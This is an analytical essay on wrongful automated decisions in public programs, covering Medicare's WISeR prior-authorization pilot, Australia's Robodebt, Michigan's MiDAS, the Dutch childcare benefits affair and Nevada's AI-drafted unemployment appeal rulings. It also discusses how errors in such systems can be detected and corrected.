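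One company handles approval requests in each state. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the process. A doctor can request approval in advance, or treat the patient and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. The company normally has three days to answer a request, or two if a delay could seriously endanger the patient. It can use software to approve requests, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. CMS excluded emergency care and services that would be substantially risky to delay, which is a reasonable way to keep the most irreversible harm out of the trial.

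After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and discuss it with another clinician. Each attempt restarts the company's deadline. If the company refuses twice and approves the third request, and the doctor's office takes a week after each refusal to collect more records, the patient waits 23 days even though the company has met every deadline.

A formal appeal is harder to reach. According to CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), it is available only after the doctor has provided the treatment, billed Medicare and had the claim denied. The patient therefore has to risk being billed for the treatment before anyone hears the appeal, and few people could take that risk for a $21,200 skin substitute.

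### What the contractors earn from a refusal

The companies receive a share of the money their refusals save Medicare. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS for records about the trial, puts that share at up to 20 percent (Fierce Healthcare, *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*).

Suppose a company refuses 100 requests for a treatment that costs $2,000, and none of the requests later leads to a paid claim. The saving is $200,000. If Medicare used to deny 3 percent of such claims, CMS reduces the saving to $194,000, and a 20 percent share would be $38,800.

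As safeguards, CMS pays a company only once for repeated refusals of the same request within 120 days, makes it bear the cost of reviewing resubmissions, and withdraws the payment if an appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions, cuts payments to companies that are inaccurate or slow, and can expel them.

Most of these safeguards work only if the doctor or patient persists. If a patient gives up after a wrong refusal, the company earns as much as it would from a correct one, unless an audit catches the mistake. Audits therefore matter more than the repayment rule, particularly for patients who are too ill or tired to keep trying.

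Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington argues that the pay structure rewards delay as well as denial. Her argument is stronger for denial, because a late approval saves Medicare nothing and so earns the company nothing. But a company that pays for its own reviewers has a reason to hire as few as it can, and the queue formula shows that waits grow sharply when reviewers are nearly always busy.

### Reported delays and the agency's reply

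Doctors in Washington state reported waiting 15 to 20 days for answers, according to *In Letter to RFK Jr., Cantwell Demands Changes*, from Sen. Cantwell's office. The state's hospital association told Cantwell that procedures hospitals used to complete within two weeks were taking four to eight weeks. Her office's *WISeR Snapshot Report*, which draws on data from 16 hospitals, finds that patients wait two to four times as long as before.

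Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle, has a narrowed spinal canal and can barely walk 100 yards. He was refused one part of his treatment, which effectively blocked the whole procedure, Fu reports in *New Medicare program using AI leaves WA patients in pain*. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City for his spinal injections. When he arrived in February, he learned that he now needed approval, and he had to return about a month later, Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*.

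Hospitals and doctors earn money from these procedures, and Cantwell opposes the trial, so their figures should be treated with some caution. Some of the longer waits may also include resubmissions, or requests that went through Medicare's regional claims contractors, which CMS warns can take more than 72 hours. But CMS has no motive to exaggerate, and its enforcement supports the complaints. It ordered Virtix Health, the company for Washington, to submit a corrective plan for missing the 72-hour limit, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

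There were problems outside Washington too. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) introduces about 1,000 pages of records that EFF obtained through its lawsuit, including contracts, status reports and complaints. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that within three months CMS had asked at least four of the six companies for information or corrective plans because of late answers, technical failures and poor communication. Either a shortage of reviewers or faulty software could explain the late answers.

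CMS replies that WISeR doesn't change what Medicare covers, and that a clinician, not a machine, makes every recommendation to refuse a request. It expects software to approve many requests in much less than 72 hours. It also cites an evaluation of its earlier use of prior authorization for repeated, scheduled ambulance journeys, which found no increase in emergency visits, hospital admissions or deaths. That evidence is relevant, but those measures wouldn't show whether a patient spent two extra months in pain.

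In the first independent study of the trial, Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared how much treatment patients received in the six states and in the rest of the country, before and after January 2026. Spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0 percent and the other targeted services by 19.5 percent, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Services that CMS had considered for the trial but left out didn't decline, which makes prior authorization the likely cause of the drop.

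The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that the drop in injections shrank from about 21 percent in the first three months to 9 percent in the next three. Doctors may have learned what the companies wanted to see, or the companies may have become faster. The researchers couldn't tell whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary, so the study supports neither CMS's claim that it is protecting patients nor its critics' claim that it is harming them.

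CMS plans to expand its Medicare prior authorization trial. In July, Senate Republicans defeated an attempt to end it (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). CMS is also introducing an exemption for doctors with at least ten requests and a 90 percent approval rate (National Law Review, 2026, *Willy Wonka and WISeR*). The exemption should spare reliable doctors some paperwork, but it may do little to shorten the queue for clinician review, since software could have approved most of the requests it removes.

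A more direct remedy would be to treat any request as approved if the company hasn't answered within 72 hours, as some US states already require of private insurers. The company would then lose its chance of a payment whenever it answered late, and patients wouldn't wait longer because of its staffing decisions. But dishonest suppliers could flood a company with requests to get them approved by default, so CMS might have to exclude skin substitutes, which account for much of the suspected waste.

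## Correcting thousands of wrong decisions at once

Suppose the mother who lost her welfare payments because a program wrongly matched her with another woman wins her hearing within a week. The agency restores her $600 a month, but the program still matches people by name, so it stops other families' payments the next morning. Each family then has to discover and prove the same mistake.

Many people never challenge a wrong automated decision. Some don't know that a program made the decision, let alone that the program made the same mistake in thousands of other cases. Others know the result is wrong but no longer have the documents to prove it. Someone with a strong case may get a full refund before the hearing, which is good for that person but means no judge rules on the program.

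The reason a claimant won also matters, and a simple count of reversals doesn't record it. The agency learns little about anyone else's case when a claimant wins because she found a missing payslip, but if she wins because the agency had no right to calculate debts the way it did, every debt it calculated that way is in doubt.

### How income averaging created debts

The Australian government used a program popularly known as Robodebt to recover welfare overpayments from about July 2015 to November 2019 (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, a Federal Court judgment). Welfare payments depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the program used tax office income figures that covered longer periods. It divided that income evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

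Suppose a student receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. For half the year she has no job and correctly reports no income. She then leaves the benefit and works for 13 fortnights at A$1,000 each. The tax office records A$13,000 for the year, which averages A$500 over 26 fortnights. The program calculates that her benefit should have been A$300 in each fortnight she claimed it. It bills her for A$200 × 13, or A$2,600, although she owes nothing.

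Every figure in her file is correct, so a right to correct her data wouldn't help. The mistake is assuming that she earned the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for a later public inquiry, writes in Austaxpolicy that this assumption fits students particularly badly because the academic year and the tax year differ. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he had warned about averaging in 2017 and thought at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

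The program also shifted the burden of proof. The government asked the student to explain the difference between the two income figures and, if she didn't supply enough information, treated the difference as a debt. It could then take the money from her later benefits, her tax refund or her bank account. The claims went back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), so she might have needed payslips from a café that closed years earlier.

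The law required the government to prove each debt. Murphy (2021) stated in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* that a debt was invalid if officials relied only on averaged tax data and had no evidence that the person had earned a steady income.

### Why 424 tribunal rulings didn't stop it

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won. On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the debts were unlawful. The tribunal rejected averaging in at least 424 cases, according to a minister's account in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The government neither appealed these decisions nor changed its policy. Even if all 424 people got all their money back, they were only about one in 1,000 of the people the government wrongly pursued.

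The tribunal didn't normally publish its first-level decisions, but an appeal to its second level would have made the cases public, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. By not appealing, the department could accept each loss without publicity and keep using the method on everyone else.

The manager of the department's appeals branch told the inquiry that she hadn't read a key ruling. She said her branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 of the tribunal's yearly decisions, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). That is about 33 decisions a year for each employee. The staff had other work, but the department needed only a few of them to look for rulings about its method.

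The government nearly kept the question out of the Federal Court too, by settling. In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid brought a test case for Madeleine Masterton, and the government cancelled her debt before a judge could rule on it. It also withdrew the debt of a second client, Deanna Amato, but it had already taken her tax refund, and her claim for interest helped the case continue. In November 2019 the government conceded that Amato's debt was unlawful and stopped raising debts based only on income averaging.

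### Refunds first, compensation much later

The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2020 it agreed to refund what it had collected. A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of a large group, led to a further settlement of about A$112 million in 2021. Almost a third of the group received none of that settlement, according to *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient* (Williams, McEwan and Carter, 2021).

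When Murphy approved that settlement, he called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that officials had known it was unlawful. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, then uncovered thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the group applied to reopen the case, and the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more. Beach approved the new settlement in June 2026.

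People from whom the government took money it wasn't owed can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without proving any loss. Some others can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may lead to a much larger payment. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. The administrators expect to finish the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individually assessed ones by the end of July 2028, about 13 years after the scheme began.

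People had to register to get any money, and about 116,000 did. One objector pointed out that many in the group were vulnerable and might not realise they had to register, since the 2021 settlement hadn't required it. The objection seems fair for the A$1,750 payments, because the government can tell from its own records who qualifies. Any money left over goes back to the government.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

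Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The program checked for differences between what workers and their employers had reported. According to the plaintiffs' account, described by a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), MiDAS then sent the worker a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether the worker had deliberately given false information. The plaintiffs said the program found workers guilty of fraud if they didn't reply within ten days or if it classed their answers as unsatisfactory.

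Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found a job. Lawsuits also alleged that MiDAS spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month period, much as Robodebt did over a year. The consequences were harsher than in Australia. The state could demand the benefits back with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, so a worker accused of wrongly receiving $2,000 could owe $10,000 before interest.

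The agency later re-examined 22,427 of the automated findings and reversed 93 percent of them. By August 2017 it had completed a wider review.

| How the agency made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share it found to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

These add up to about 44,000 wrong findings. Some of these workers may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake, because the review asked only whether they had committed fraud. The agency may also have given its staff different kinds of cases from those it left to MiDAS, so the gap between the two rates doesn't measure how much the staff helped. But a process that wrongly accuses people of fraud 44 percent of the time is unacceptable, whether or not staff take part in it.

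In *Zynda v. Zimmer*, a trade union and several workers sued in federal court to change the system, and the 2017 settlement committed the agency to reviewing its old fraud findings. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, Grant Bauserman, who had lost his tax refunds to a false fraud finding, sought money for himself and others in the same position.

The state argued that Bauserman had missed a six-month deadline. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the deadline ran from the day the state took his money, not the day it sent the notice. Without that ruling, many people would have lost their claims before they noticed any harm. In 2022 the court held that people could claim damages from the state for violating their right to due process under the Michigan constitution. The state settled for $20 million that October, seven years after Bauserman sued.

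### When judges accept the agency's rule

In Australia the tribunal got the law right and the government ignored its rulings, whereas in the Netherlands the highest court for these cases supported the tax authority. The Dutch tax authority required parents who received childcare benefits to pay part of the cost themselves. If they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, it often demanded the whole year's benefit back. A family that received €10,000 and fell €300 short on its share could owe the full €10,000.

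The authority used a risk model to choose which applications to check, but the harshest part was the all-or-nothing rule officials applied to everyone caught. The Council of State, the final court of appeal on benefits, upheld that rule for years, until October 2019. In a 2021 review of its own rulings, it admitted that it had taken too long to change its position. By then a parliamentary inquiry had criticised lawmakers and judges as well as officials, and the government had resigned.

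Once the highest court accepts a rule, later appeals become harder to win, and lawyers have good reason to advise families against appealing. The number of successful appeals then falls, which could make it look as if the agency is making fewer mistakes.

### Nevada's AI-drafted appeal rulings

Nevada plans to automate part of the unemployment appeals process. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) reports that the state's unemployment agency had about 40,000 appeals waiting in 2023 and 10,000 by the summer of 2024. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the agency's chief information officer explains that it couldn't easily clear the backlog by hiring more appeals referees, the officials who hear these cases, because they need specialised legal knowledge.

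In Nevada unemployment appeals, a referee still hears both sides. A Google language model then reads the transcript and documents and drafts a ruling, which the referee must approve. The model looks up relevant passages in a database of state unemployment law and earlier appeals, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*.

The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation had still not introduced its AI tool for unemployment appeals in March 2026, though it expected to do so within weeks, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. Poor accuracy had delayed the tool. In tests on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong law and overlooked documents, faults that the agency's director says his staff have fixed. The department's 2025 award entry, *Transforming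 Public Service*, had already claimed a "successful implementation" that cut decision times by up to 75 percent.

*Wrong answers, faster*, a later opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, describes the tool as already in use. It gives no results from live appeals, and none seem to be public yet.

The model takes about five minutes and the referee's check another 10 to 30, for a total of 15 to 35. Writing a ruling without the model takes from ten minutes to several hours, so using it could save hours on a complicated appeal but slow down a simple one. A referee who spends 30 minutes on a case that used to take three hours also has much less time to find a document that the model missed.

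The contract requires 90 percent of the draft rulings to be correct, as judged by state workers, so one in ten could still be wrong. If most of those errors involve people who left a job because of illness, that group could lose nearly every case.

Human referees make mistakes too, but they don't all make the same ones, and a disagreement between two of them can reveal that a rule is unclear. Referees are less likely to disagree if they all start from drafts written by the same model. An old ruling in the database could also keep influencing new drafts after a court has rejected its reasoning, so someone has to remove or correct it.

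The tool would let Nevada see exactly what referees changed, if the state keeps each draft with the final ruling. According to Gizmodo, the agency planned for an oversight committee to meet weekly during development and quarterly afterwards. Quarterly meetings are too infrequent to catch a serious repeated error in time, since the model could draft thousands of rulings between them.

### Spotting a repeated error

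An agency can record the reason for every override and successful appeal, along with the rule or software version involved. Staff could choose from a short list of reasons, such as new evidence, wrong data, or a fault in the rule. If the official who carries out each tribunal decision spent two minutes on this, 13,000 decisions would take about 433 hours, roughly a quarter of one full-time job. Someone with the power to change the software must also read these records.

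The log would miss errors that nobody challenges, so the agency also needs to check cases at random. Suppose it accepts an error rate of 2 percent in its automated debts and has staff check 200 of them. At that rate, staff should find about four errors. The agency could decide in advance to suspend the program if they found ten or more. The chance of a suspension would be less than 1 percent if the true error rate were 2 percent, and a suspension would be almost certain if the rate were 10 percent. At an hour per case, the checks would take one person five weeks.

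Michigan would have needed a much smaller sample, because an official who checked ten of the automated fraud findings at random could have expected nine to be wrong.

A ruling that the method is unlawful calls for a different trigger, because one such ruling can affect every case. The agency could be given 60 days to appeal or stop using the method. It should be free to appeal, because the tribunal might be wrong, but not to keep using the method without appealing. This would mean more appeals and legal costs, though even one appeal in early 2017 could have made Robodebt's legal problem public.

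### Suspending a program and reopening old cases

Robodebt collected an average of about A$14 million a month. The Royal Commission found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent in early 2017. Pausing it for three months at that point would have delayed collecting about A$43 million. The two settlements could cost the government A$660.5 million on top of the refunds.

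Suspension is harder when the same program also pays benefits, since switching it off would stop correct payments. The agency would then have to suspend only the refusals and cuts, which would mean paying some people who don't qualify. It also needs enough staff to handle the cases by hand, and an agency that has dismissed those staff may be unable to turn its software off.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials generally stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it. That protects people who object, but to protect people who never answer a debt letter, the agency must stop collecting from everyone the suspect method affected.

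Suspension doesn't help people who have already paid. To correct their cases, the agency needs records of which decisions used the faulty rule, the legal power to reopen cases after the deadline for appeal, and current addresses. Abiri argues that a second look should lead to remedies that "fix both outcomes and rules" if automated authority is to be acceptable.

An agency can re-examine each case or cancel all of them. Re-examining Michigan's 62,784 cases at half an hour each would take more than 31,000 hours, or about 17 years of work for one person. Cancelling them all would be quick, but it would also discard the roughly 30 percent of fraud findings that held up. A reasonable compromise is for the agency to cancel every penalty at once, return the money, and then reopen only the cases where it has real evidence. Some people who committed fraud would keep money they should repay, but the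 agency would once again have to prove its accusations.

### Class actions, ombudsmen and regulators

When an agency won't correct its own wrong decisions, outsiders have to step in. A class action needs a legal question that the whole group shares, people willing to represent the group, and lawyers who can wait years for payment. The patients suing UnitedHealthcare over nH Predict, for example, still need the court's permission to sue as a class.

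Compensating people through a legal settlement is also expensive. About a fifth of the 2026 Robodebt settlement goes to administration (up to A$60 million), legal costs (up to A$13.5 million) and the company that funded the litigation (A$35 million). The administration alone could cost more than A$500 for each registered person, some of whom will receive A$1,000. Much of that expense comes from assessing people individually, which may be worth it for those who suffered serious harm, but refunding everyone else early would have been far cheaper.

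An ombudsman is an official who investigates complaints about public bodies for free and can often start an investigation without a complaint. But ombudsmen usually only make recommendations, and they depend on what the agency tells them. Australia's ombudsman examined Robodebt in 2017. According to Beach, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later found that officials had obtained the resulting report by deception. The commission therefore recommended a legal duty for officials to assist the ombudsman and stronger powers for the ombudsman to demand information.

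Regulators can go further if the law lets them order changes or impose fines. They need technical staff and access to the software, which may belong to a private company. Several US states can depend on the same supplier. A 2022 cyberattack on one company, Geographic Solutions, disrupted employment websites in 22 states, according to Gorge News Center's *Wyden, Warren, Probe Third-Party Vendors on Disruptions to Unemployment Benefits* (2026). A faulty rule in shared software could spread just as widely, and a court order against one state wouldn't necessarily fix it in the others. A regulator could require the supplier to warn all its customers.

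### What Australia and Michigan have changed

Michigan changed its law in 2017 so that the agency can no longer find someone guilty of fraud solely because a computer found a discrepancy. An employee must examine the facts and decide independently whether the person acted deliberately. The change addresses the worst feature of MiDAS, but the 44 percent error rate in cases with human involvement suggests that the state should also test how well those employees decide.

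Australia's Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. Agencies would have to offer a clear way to seek review, explain in plain language on their websites how they use automation, and release their rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. The commission also proposed a body to monitor and audit these systems. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle, in its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

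Progress on the framework has been slow. The government began a public consultation in November 2024. Two years after the inquiry, the welfare organisation ACOSS complained that the government had not carried out all the recommendations (Open Forum, *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on*). In March 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for a law with mandatory safeguards and oversight (Chaney, 2026, *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*).

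Reforms to appeals have moved faster. A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024, and it must publish decisions that reach significant conclusions of law or have significant implications for government policy. This would make it harder for a department to lose hundreds of similar cases without the public noticing. The legislation that created the tribunal also restored the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that can look for system-wide problems.

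From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will also require agencies and many businesses to state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they make or support with computer programs that use personal information. The student could have learned from such a policy that a program was involved in calculating her debt, but not that the program treated her income as the same every fortnight.
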